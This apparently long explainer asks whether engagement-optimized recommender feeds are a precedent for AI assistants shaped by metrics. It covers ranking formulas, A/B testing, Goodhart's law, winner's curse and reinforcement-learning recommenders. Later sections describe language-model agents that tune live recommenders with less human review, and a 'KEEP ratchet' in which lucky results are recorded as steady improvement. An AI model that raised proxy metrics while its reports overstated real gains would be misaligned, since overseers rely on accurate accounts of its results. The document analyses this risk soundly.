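# Recommender systems as a precedent for AI assistants shaped by metrics

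## How a ranked feed works and why it is cited as a precedent

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user from a collection too large to look through. Such systems produce Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. The first ones date from the mid-1990s, when they helped readers of Usenet, then the main discussion forum on the internet, cope with the number of posts. One of these, GroupLens, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke. *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that it was hard to get people to rate things, and that designers turned to actions users took anyway, such as clicking, buying, commenting and watching. The industry calls these actions engagement.

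Social media platforms adopted ranking late. In 2010, Facebook still ordered posts with a short formula whose weights engineers had set by hand, for instance placing photos above text, and Twitter had no ranked feed until 2016. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). All the large platforms now use machine learning to rank posts.

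Writers on AI safety are interested in these feeds because nobody built them as agents with aims, yet years of trial and error, guided by measurement, made them good at raising certain metrics. This also had effects that their builders say they did not intend. Perhaps the same can happen to AI assistants, the general-purpose language-model products that answer requests and carry out tasks. Whether this inference is sound depends a good deal on which part of a feed does the optimizing.

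### From the whole stock to one screen

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, drew on company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found that platforms use much the same pipeline. Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, often millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. On platforms where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates are the recent posts from those accounts. On others, a small model that needs little compute does a rough version of the full ranking.

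X, formerly Twitter, uses one component to fetch recent posts from followed accounts and another to search everything else, according to the notes to code released in May 2026 (X, 2026). The search component turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

Next, for each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions if the post appears. X's model predicts fifteen, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The model learns from users' past actions, so its estimates in effect reflect how similar people reacted to similar posts. The predictions are weak for any one person. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions work much better in aggregate, across many users and posts.

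A value function then combines the predictions into one score:

Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values that action. Platforms usually add terms for quality, with negative weights for things like clickbait.

Suppose a friend's holiday photos and an angry news story from an unfamiliar page could each appear at the top of a user's screen. The weights below come from an illustration by Thorburn and colleagues, which *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) prints in full. The predictions are made up. Dwell time, the time a user spends looking at a post, is measured in minutes.

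| Term | Weight | Photographs: prediction → points | News story: prediction → points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.80 |
| Expected dwell time | 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.80 |
| *Engagement subtotal* | | *0.95* | *2.15* |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 → 0 | 0.08 → −0.80 |
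| **Score** | | **0.95** | **0.65** |

On engagement alone, the news story scores well above the photographs. The two quality terms lower its score by 1.50 points, which puts the photographs first. Raising the weight on sharing from 10 to 15 then adds 0.05 points to the photographs and 0.40 to the story, so the story leads again, by 1.05 to 1.00. The posts and the predictions about the user stay the same throughout.

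The last step adjusts the list as a whole. The system scores each post separately, so the top ten could all come from one person or concern one scandal. X therefore lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that variety may reduce engagement in the short run but still keep people on the platform longer, so such corrections can serve the company as well as the reader.

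Platforms long kept the weights in their ranking formulas secret. Narayanan noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula in 2023, but kept the weights outside the released code because staff changed them so often. On 13 August 2026, X added its working weights to the public code. Copying a link to a post has forty times the weight of liking it, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026). The weights multiply the probability of each action, so a rare action such as copying a link needs a large weight to have much effect on the ranking.

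Companies may set weights by hand, vary them by user, or let an algorithm search for the set that maximizes another outcome, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports no consensus on how to do this search. It is hard because experiments must be so large and long that a platform can try only a few combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by hidden differences between users.

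### Four meanings of "maximize"

The same paper clears up a common confusion. When someone claims that a platform maximizes engagement, the claim could concern any of four levels.

| Level | What the company uses the metric for | Typical metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goal | Targets for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
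| Holdout goal | Judging a team's work over 6–12 months against a group of users who did not get the new features | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch goal | Deciding whether to release one feature, after a test of a week or two | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | Scoring one post for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The levels can conflict. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* says that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while their leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a little more retention. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the value function for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch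 test would probably have favored dropping the quality terms, while a long holdout would have favored keeping them. The claim that Facebook maximizes engagement may therefore be roughly true of its scoring formula but false of the company as a whole.

### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Nearly every number in that table is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for something important but hard to measure. Narayanan explains that platforms rely on engagement because nobody can trace how showing one post affects a firm's revenue next year or a user's contentment, but every post immediately produces a record of whether the user reacted.

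Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people make it a goal. Partnership on AI gives clickbait as an example of the underlying mismatch between a measure and what it is meant to track. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader, but people click on clickbait even when the article has little value to them.

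Let M be the metric, V the value to the user and E everything else that moves the metric, so that M = V + E. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a post that is 2 points above average on M is, on average, only 1 point above average on V. Choosing by M still helps the user, but only half as much as the difference in M. If E tends to be high where V is low, the benefit shrinks, and if that tendency is strong enough, choosing by M serves the user worse than picking at random.

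Many participants in the 2024 workshop had seen something like that bad case on their own platforms, where predicted engagement rose as quality scores fell. They added that the pattern does not hold everywhere, and a quality score is only a proxy for V. One likely cause is that clicks and views mostly capture fast, emotional reactions and miss considered judgment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes this point about behavioral data in general. Publishers can make matters worse by manufacturing E once they know what the metric rewards.

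### The trained model and the outer loop

Arguments about feeds often conflate two processes that involve optimization. The first is training, which produces the prediction model and, in the standard design, aims only for accuracy. Correctly predicting that a user will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting that the user will share it. The second is an outer loop in which staff propose changes to the weights, the candidate sources or the model itself, try them on live users in A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two versions) and keep those that improve a metric. Most of the sustained pressure toward higher retention comes from this outer loop. Sorting posts by score also maximizes expected engagement, but only for the next screen.

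An optimizer is any system or process that reliably moves the world toward higher values of some measure, whether or not it represents that measure as a goal. Natural selection, for example, produces faster antelopes without anyone planning them. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions for their expected later consequences, as a chess program does when it gives up a knight to win the queen four moves later. A feed and the company that runs it can together be a powerful optimizer even if the only agents involved are employees.

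If users with narrow, predictable tastes are easier to keep engaged, an agent that aimed at engagement over years would have a reason to narrow people's tastes. A ranker that sorts by the next click could do so only as a by-product, perhaps because the outer loop happened to keep a change that had this effect.

In *CORAL* (2026), a language model takes over work that engineers used to do in tuning a live recommender. In each cycle it reads the recommender's operating signals, compares them with a record of its past changes and their measured results, and applies a new change within a fixed budget. A/B tests on two large social platforms showed gains in engagement and serving efficiency. The ranker in such a setup may still only predict, but the loop around it contains software that comes close to the definition of an agent.

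### The precedent argument

Vendrov and Nixon made an early version of the argument in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that platforms tune recommenders for numbers that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. This effort combined thousands of engineers, machine learning and a large share of the world's computing power, and they called it "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world". In their account, it produced extremely addictive software that harmed relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalized people. They proposed research on recommenders that serve users' considered wishes, partly as practice for much more capable AI, and guessed that solving the problem for recommenders might solve 1 to 10% of the problem for such AI.

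Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the essay's evidence of harm and found it unconvincing. The evidence consisted of four links: two to news articles, one to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, which gave no reason to blame recommenders rather than, say, email. Shah concluded that nobody had made the case that recommenders were a major problem, not that they were harmless. A note added to the essay on 18 October 2021 acknowledged that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative" but said the main argument did not strongly depend on it.

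In the same discussion, one author said that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts software by trial and error toward a reward, can carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah thought that most systems trained this way were better understood as repeating what had worked before, though some of the very largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions. A Netflix engineer asked how anyone would know that a recommender was failing its users without a way to measure how well it served their interests.

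For feeds to serve as a precedent for AI assistants, five things need to be true:

1. **No goal-pursuing design.** Companies built rankers to predict reactions and sort posts, without planning for later consequences.
2. **Selection by metrics.** Over years, companies kept the changes that raised engagement or retention and dropped most of the rest.
3. **Effective optimization.** The selection worked, and the chosen numbers rose well above where they would otherwise have been.
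4. **Unchosen side effects.** The process also changed users, publishers or public life in ways that nobody at the companies chose.
5. **A similar process for assistants.** Developers now select versions of AI assistants by comparable measures of use or approval.

If so, assistants could become good at raising such measures, with similar side effects, even if no developer gives them that aim.

The first premise would fail if major platforms run rankers that plan over weeks or months. Feeds would then be a different warning, about agents with badly chosen goals. Narayanan offers some support for the premise. He writes that although platforms have hired hundreds of psychologists, little human insight into what hooks people goes into the ranking, which mostly finds patterns in behavior. X has since removed every hand-made feature from its system. That is evidence against manipulation being deliberately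 written into the code, though a model could still learn it from the data.

The third premise has the strongest initial support. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often than users with the full ranking system, and the effects lasted months or years. The full system also included quality terms, so the difference cannot be attributed to engagement prediction alone.

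The fourth premise requires that the effects exist and that nobody chose them. On the second requirement, Narayanan argues that engineers have very little control over how their rankers affect the flow of information. Facebook's 2018 change in favor of friends and family, for example, ended up giving divisive posts more reach. But a company that learns of a side effect and leaves the setting alone has chosen it from then on. As for whether the effects exist, Vendrov and Nixon's concession does not undermine their proposal, because the research they proposed might be worth doing anyway. The precedent argument does need the side effects to be real, because without them feeds are just an example of software that got better at its job.

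On the fifth premise, Vendrov and Nixon already counted personal assistant software as a kind of recommender, though a less central one, because its users state what they want. Narayanan similarly distinguishes search from feeds, because a search term constrains the results fairly tightly, whereas a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. Requests to an assistant will vary greatly in how much they constrain the answer, from a unit conversion to an open-ended conversation about someone's marriage.

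## Product experiments: how repeated A/B tests select for a metric

The outer loop that tunes a feed consists largely of A/B tests, and a big company runs thousands of them a year. *Introduction and Motivation* is the first chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn. It opens with a test that shows all the steps.

### One test from start to finish

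In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, proposed lengthening ad headlines by joining the first line of an ad's text to its title. The idea sat in a backlog as a low priority for over six months, until a developer saw how easy it would be to code and wrote it. Software then randomly assigned users to a control group, which saw the old headlines, or a treatment group, which saw the new ones. Such software assigns users by applying a fixed formula to their identifiers. The results are effectively random, but each person sees the same version on every visit. Bing logged what both groups did and computed the same metrics for each. Because the assignment was random, any difference too large for chance had to come from the headlines.

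Within hours an alarm went off because the treatment group was bringing in too much money, which usually means a bug such as double billing. This time the increase was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Microsoft repeated the test several times over a long period.

*Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2016), a set of slides from Kohavi's time as head of experimentation at Microsoft, describes how most tests run. A test starts with a small share of users, and experimenters look for big movements in the most important metrics within 15 minutes. Software shuts down tests with disastrous results, and the rest run for a week or two. Measurement errors can reverse a test's result. When MSN, Microsoft's web portal, raised the number of rotating stories at the top of its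 home page from 12 to 16, the test showed a clear loss because the heaviest users had become so active that a filter mistook them for bots and dropped them from the data. Once Microsoft fixed the filter, 16 stories did much better than 12.

Managers then decide whether to launch. They weigh the measured effect along with costs and benefits that the metrics miss, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities.

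By 2013 Bing had more than 200 tests running on any given day (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, 2013). It later passed 10,000 a year, and Meta runs hundreds of thousands. Most of the ideas tested fail. At Microsoft, about a third improved the metric they were meant to improve. At Bing and Google, where years of tuning had used up the easy gains, the success rate on some measures was 10–20%.

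### The overall evaluation criterion

A test tracks many metrics, and a change may improve some while worsening others. Companies therefore choose in advance an overall evaluation criterion, the measure they will use to pick the winner. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list "fitness function" among its other names. The criterion is often a weighted mix of several metrics. It has to show a change within a week or two and still predict what the company wants in the long run. Active days per user is one candidate. Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, because revenue alone would favor filling the page with ads.

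*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) analyzes the best-known warning about bad criteria, a Bing bug that gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who could not find what they wanted searched again and the ads looked better next to bad results. Executives had set Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search as top long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to raise them, so the bug counted as a large success by those measures.

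To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues took the query count apart:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users isn't a useful measure in a test because the experimenter sets the size of the groups. Queries per session should go down if people are finding what they want faster. Sessions per user, which indicates how often people come back, is the only one of these measures that should clearly go up.

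Suppose a user has 10 search sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If bad results push queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user later loses patience and has only 8 sessions, the total drops to 17.6. Sigerson and colleagues recount a similar pattern when Bing once degraded its results on purpose. Users worked harder at their searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

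Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, but this metric hardly ever improves. Kohavi put the share of experiments that raise it at 2 in 10,000. A standard significance test wrongly flags 5% of changes that have no effect, half of them as improvements, so 10,000 tests would produce about 250 false improvements alongside the two real ones. Sessions per user can still reveal serious harm, such as a broken mobile release that drove users away. But it rarely helps a team choose between variants, so most of those choices will depend on metrics that respond more readily.

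A sensible-sounding target can fail too. In his slides, Kohavi describes a hypothetical manager who learns that 2% of searches return nothing and assigns a team to reduce that figure. The team succeeds by making the site return something for every search, even if the results are irrelevant. When Kohavi searched for brochure paper on an Amazon shopping service, it returned toilet paper. Companies do correct such mistakes. Bing was revising its criterion every year, and YouTube moved from clicks toward watch time in 2012.

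### What a hundred small wins add up to

Successful changes typically move a key metric by 0.1% to 2%. To detect effects this small, each arm of the test (the control group or the treatment group) needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

users, where σ² is the variance of the metric across users and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, which together give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7.

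If people spend an average of 30 minutes a day on a feed, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a 0.5% effect is 0.15 minutes, or nine seconds. Detecting it requires 16 × 900 ÷ 0.0225 = 640,000 users per arm. Detecting a 0.2% effect, which is less than four seconds, requires 4 million per arm. Nobody designing a feed could spot a four-second difference by watching people use it, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can repeatedly select for it.

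If a company makes 100 launches that each raise usage by 0.2%, and the effects last and multiply, usage rises by about 22% (1.002¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.22). Bing's relevance team also accumulated small gains. Its several hundred people aimed to raise a single metric by 2% a year, measured by adding up the effects of everything they launched.

Such sums are too high if they use the effects measured in the tests used to choose what to launch. Among many proposals, those with the best results tend to have been lucky, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the true effects of a team's ideas scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1% (about two million users per arm in the example above). A measured effect of +0.2% is just large enough to be statistically significant, but on average half of it is luck. A hundred such launches would raise usage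 by about 10.5%, not the 22% calculated from the measured effects.

Bing dealt with this by retesting each successful idea in a fresh "certification" test and giving the team credit only for the second result. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes another remedy, which is to split the data from one experiment, choose the winner on one part and measure its effect on the other. Neither method accounts for effects that fade or overlap. In a Pinterest test, badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. A long holdout accounts for such effects too, but most platforms do not run one for more than a business quarter.

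### When the length of the test changes the answer

Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, but effects on retention take longer to build. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a change in ranking on social media reaches half its eventual effect on daily users after about a month. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, a one-week test will measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

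In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang at Google found a curve of this shape when they studied how users learn to ignore ads, or to notice them again, as the number of ads changes. Sigerson and colleagues summarize the work. The response rose steeply and then leveled off, though on phones it was still growing after many weeks. A brief test of extra ads would therefore measure the additional clicks but miss much of the effect of users learning to ignore ads. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

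The effect of a change sometimes reverses over time. When Facebook dropped some quality terms, activity rose at first but was lower two years later. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. After YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down by 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. Facebook also tried sending only relevant notifications, and time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. In each case, a team that had to decide within two weeks could easily have made the wrong choice.

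Most of the workshop's participants thought that reversals like these were rare and that published work overstates them because they make better stories. Netflix looked back at 200 tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

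That is decent evidence about ordinary product changes, but it is weaker on the cases that matter most to critics of feeds. Two months would not have been long enough for YouTube's test, let alone Facebook's. Companies also usually stop a test early when the effect is very large, so the long tests are not representative. The participants named content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. Short tests therefore seem safe for most decisions, but least reliable when the choice is between short-term attention and lasting trust.

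Staff incentives add to the problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many companies tie performance targets to engagement, and that these targets affect bonuses and promotions. An engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's clicks has little to gain from a change whose benefits take a year to appear. Optimizing for a proxy metric can also break the correlation that made it useful. One participant in the 2026 workshop described a platform where users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without affecting the underlying reason the two were correlated.

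### Evidence that the loop raised usage

The precedent argument also depends on the selection working, and the main public evidence that it does comes from groups of users kept on roughly chronological feeds. Twitter set up such a group in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2022 paper found its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. An academic experiment in 2020 found larger drops over three months on both Facebook and Instagram.

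These effects are large for a field where a 0.2% gain counts as a success. But they come from comparing a full ranking system with almost no ranking, so they combine the initial switch to machine-learned ranking with the years of tuning that followed. To measure the tuning alone, a platform would have to keep some users on an old ranker, retrained on new data but otherwise unchanged. Holdouts of 6–12 months do this on a smaller scale, for one batch of changes.

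The comparisons may also understate the effects of ranking. The "chronological" groups usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. Their members also read posts by people who were writing for a ranked feed, so any effect of ranking on what people post was present in both groups.

A 38% gap would be hard to explain if the companies' methods didn't raise usage. We still don't know how much of the gap the outer loop contributed.

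### Language models that propose the variants

Several companies have handed much of this work to language-model agents, and four accounts give enough detail to compare. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that use Google's Gemini models. *AgentX* (2026) comes from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) covers a gaming-community app owned by NetEase, and *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) covers the ranking of search suggestions at Meta.

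| Account | Scale | Result on live users | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | About 100 experiments a week, against 1–10 by hand | Up to +0.08% on a YouTube-wide metric per change | The initial idea; review of the measured results |
| *AgentX* | 374 ideas in three weeks, 10 of them fit to launch | +0.561% time in the app | Review of proposals and of flagged risks |
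| Zhang and colleagues | 1,586 completed offline evaluations | Nine launch reviews with gains, up to +1.73% viewing time in one | Which changes go to live tests; full launch |
| Li and colleagues | 1,097 candidates in 31 days, 325 kept | +0.23% search volume for the final model | The objective; search direction; final review |

At YouTube, one AI agent proposes changes, writes the code and starts the model training. Another chooses which candidates get live traffic and ends the unpromising tests. Some changes were technical, such as a different training algorithm. Others rewrote the reward, the formula that defines a good outcome for the ranking model. After searching the logs for patterns, an agent added a term for whether the user was actively engaging with the site, and the YouTube-wide metric rose by 0.05%. Engineers used to choose these proxies, but here they set the higher-level metrics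 and the software looked for a proxy that would raise them. The gains are tiny, but on average they beat 64% of the manual launches of the previous six months on that metric. The language model cost about $20,000 for half a year.

Faster trials also produce more lucky winners. Zhang and colleagues describe a "KEEP ratchet", in which a change that beats the current best score by a set margin becomes part of the baseline for every later trial. If the change won by luck, the record still shows an improvement, and enough of these look like steady progress. In the setup they audited, the margin was about as large as the ordinary spread of scores among candidates. Engineers had not enabled the setting that adjusts for noise, so one lucky run could change the baseline.

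Each batch run by Meta's agents included an extra run to gauge the noise, which gave some protection against mistaking chance for improvement. Even so, 325 accepted changes produced a live gain of 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points), and the search screen, whose speed was not part of the agents' objective, took longer to appear. An earlier version of the system had optimized a metric that overweighted easy predictions, until engineers noticed that its gains did not carry over to live users.

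The choice of objective also mattered at Pinterest. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes agents that directly edit the numbers inside a trained recommender. Six edited versions, chosen for how well they found items that users would engage with in any way, each went to about 10 million users for around a week. All six raised the rate of closeups (taps that open a larger view of an item), which make up most of the engagement data, but saves sometimes fell. Participants in the 2024 workshop had said that deliberate actions such as bookmarking matter more in the long run, so these versions could raise total engagement but reduce retention, which a week-long test is too short to show.

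Kuaishou limits how much a change can harm other metrics, but exceeding these limits mostly leads to human review. Only severe harm blocks a change outright, and a change with a large enough benefit can go ahead despite moderate harm.

With agents, engineers' time no longer limits how many experiments a company can run, but the supply of users and days still does. In the live tests of *A/B Agent* (2026), another such system, each round used 10% of real traffic, plus a control group of the same size. Companies therefore do more of the selection offline. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) train small versions of a model and extrapolate to predict whether a change will help at full size, using about 55% of the compute of one full training run. Despite the title, they compare models on stored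 data, without live users. Methods like this let a company try far more ideas, but they don't reveal an effect that takes two years to appear.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Repeated A/B testing has the main elements of natural selection. Teams compare variants, keep those that do best on a metric, and start the next round from them. They don't need to understand why a variant won, and Kohavi points out that the test doesn't show why.

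Product changes differ from mutations because engineers propose them for a reason, but the failure rates make this difference much less important. If eight or nine ideas in ten fail, and nobody can tell beforehand which, then the criterion for keeping a change shapes the product more than the engineers' reasons do. Foresight does let people pursue ideas that selection alone would abandon. Bing spent two years and more than $25 million on adding results from Facebook and Twitter, even though the tests showed no benefit, before it gave up.

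Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is a worse match. It repeatedly calculates how to adjust every number in a model at once, up to billions of them, while an A/B test evaluates one proposed change. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare repeated testing to climbing a hill by small steps, with the risk of ending up on a low hill. A yes-or-no result that comes out "yes" 15% of the time carries about 0.6 bits of information, so 10,000 launch decisions a year carry about 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. The size of each measured effect adds a little more. The outer loop chooses among networks that gradient descent has already built, and among the targets for training them. It receives too little information to build anything as intricate as a neural network itself.

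The biggest difference from evolution is that people can reject a change that wins an A/B test. Bing did not adopt its bug as a feature. Many platforms keep quality terms that reduce engagement in the short run, and Bing's ads team has shipped monthly packages of changes that it knew would reduce revenue, because of legal requirements or limits on ad space.

But reviewers need a reason to reject a change. If it makes users trust the news less, or pushes publishers toward angrier headlines, and no metric covers this, reviewers see only the improvement in the metrics. They also miss harm that appears after the test has ended. Selection could therefore produce side effects that nobody chose, even at a company where everyone reviews the results in good faith. With automation, people can still reject changes, but they have more to review. At YouTube, experiments on the systems concerned have gone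 from at most about ten a week to about a hundred, and engineers are required only to supply the first idea and check the metrics at the end.

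## Published system designs: how far feeds pursue goals

The first premise of the precedent argument is that companies built rankers that predict reactions and sort posts without taking later consequences into account. Engineers' papers and the code released by Twitter, now X, let outsiders check this for some systems. The premise fits X well but fits YouTube less well, because by 2018 its engineers were training a recommender on what users did in the hours after each recommendation.

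### One post at a time: Twitter and X

Twitter's code of March 2023 follows the standard design, which Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. Twitter's neural network used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and its scoring sum gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. If a post would earn a like today but put the user off Twitter for a week, the formula counts only the like, because it has no term for later effects.

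Some scoring terms cover slightly more than the user's own reaction. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites an early analysis of the code release, which reported that a reply counted 150 times as much as a like if the post's author engaged with it. Such exchanges may well bring people back, and staff may have chosen the weight for that reason. If so, staff anticipated this effect, and the model only estimated how likely the exchange was.

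X replaced its prediction model in January 2026 but kept the weighted sum. According to X's notes, the new network scores each post independently of the other candidates. It therefore cannot arrange posts in a sequence, such as by putting a dull one first to make the next look better.

Some of X's hand-written rules seem aimed at longer-term results. One that Antipov describes lifts fresh posts with few views to around 15th or 16th place if the author has no more than 1,000 followers. The lifted posts score lower than the ones they displace, so X gives up a little predicted engagement now, presumably to learn which of these authors are worth showing and to keep them posting.

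X's released code is incomplete evidence of how its feed works. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where the running system depends on something X left out. The missing parts included the ranking model and the working values of 30 weights, all set to zero in the public version, so readers could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking. The August 2026 release supplied working weights and the code that trains the ranking model, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

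The code also doesn't contain the patterns that the network has learned from users. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute about the 2023 release, argued that data matters much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Readers can therefore learn from the code that training aims at accurate prediction, but not what the network has learned about what people respond to.

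### Better predictions at LinkedIn and Meta

Recent reports from LinkedIn and Meta describe feeds that predict more accurately but show no sign of planning further ahead. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's system for recommending posts from strangers uses a language model to summarize each member's profile and posting history. The system then rates how well a post fits the member's job, industry, seniority and so on, but does not estimate what the member will do next month.

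*Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its systems have become better at predicting what Instagram users will watch next, and that people spend more time scrolling as a result. If so, a ranker may be able to raise usage without planning.

### Rewards that arrive later: YouTube

Reinforcement learning gives training a different target. The software learns a policy, a rule for choosing what to recommend, that maximizes a sum of present and future rewards:

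Return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at this step, such as minutes watched, and r₁ is the reward at the next. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 only the current reward counts, while at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value.

Suppose video A would hold a user for 10 minutes, followed by 5 more minutes of viewing at the next step, and video B would hold them for 7 minutes, followed by 12 more. A ranker that counts only the current video picks A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 14.5 and B 17.8, so a ranker that also counts later viewing picks B. The formula gives B the same value whether it is the first part of a good lecture series or a cliffhanger.

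Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) put such a method, called REINFORCE, into production at YouTube, where it chose among millions of videos. As I recall, it counted rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. The system had to learn from logs of what older systems had shown, which creates a bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this bias with a simulation from the 2018 paper, in which ten items are worth 1 to 10 points and the old system shows the worst ones most often. Without a correction, the new policy favors items 5 and 6 and picks the best item less than 5% of the time. Reweighting the data to correct for how often the old system showed each item lets the new policy find the best one.

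YouTube tested these corrections on live users one after another, using each improved version as the control for the next test. This outer loop of testing thus selected among versions of a system that already optimized for future outcomes.

SlateQ, also tested at YouTube, comes closer to planning. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) deals with the problem that a screen shows several videos at once, and the number of possible screens is enormous. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains the shortcut. If the user picks one video, and only that video affects the reward and what happens next, then

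Value of a screen = Σ P(user picks video i) × long-term value of video i

The system can estimate each video's long-term value and then choose the best set of videos to show on the screen. In the live test, this produced significantly more engagement than recommendations that ignored long-term value.

Looking much further ahead is hard because the estimates become less reliable with every step. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a new policy on sessions recorded under an old one. To correct for the difference, it multiplies one ratio per step, the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice divided by the old policy's. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few sessions with very large weights can then dominate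 the estimate.

### Facebook's notifications

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, using a platform described in *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018). Engineers define the reward as a weighted sum of logged metrics and can try new weights without rebuilding the data. For notifications, the reward was based on people's activity and the number of notifications sent.

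In an A/B test, the new policy at first performed as well as the system it was meant to replace. It then outperformed that system as it was retrained each day on data from its own recommendations.

Horizon also checks whether planning is worthwhile by testing whether the system's actions change some feature of the situation that predicts later reward. If they don't, engineers can use a simpler method that considers each choice separately. The feature could be the number of recent notifications, in which case a policy that looks ahead may learn to send fewer. It could also be a person's tastes, and a later section discusses the incentive to change those.

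### Generative recommenders

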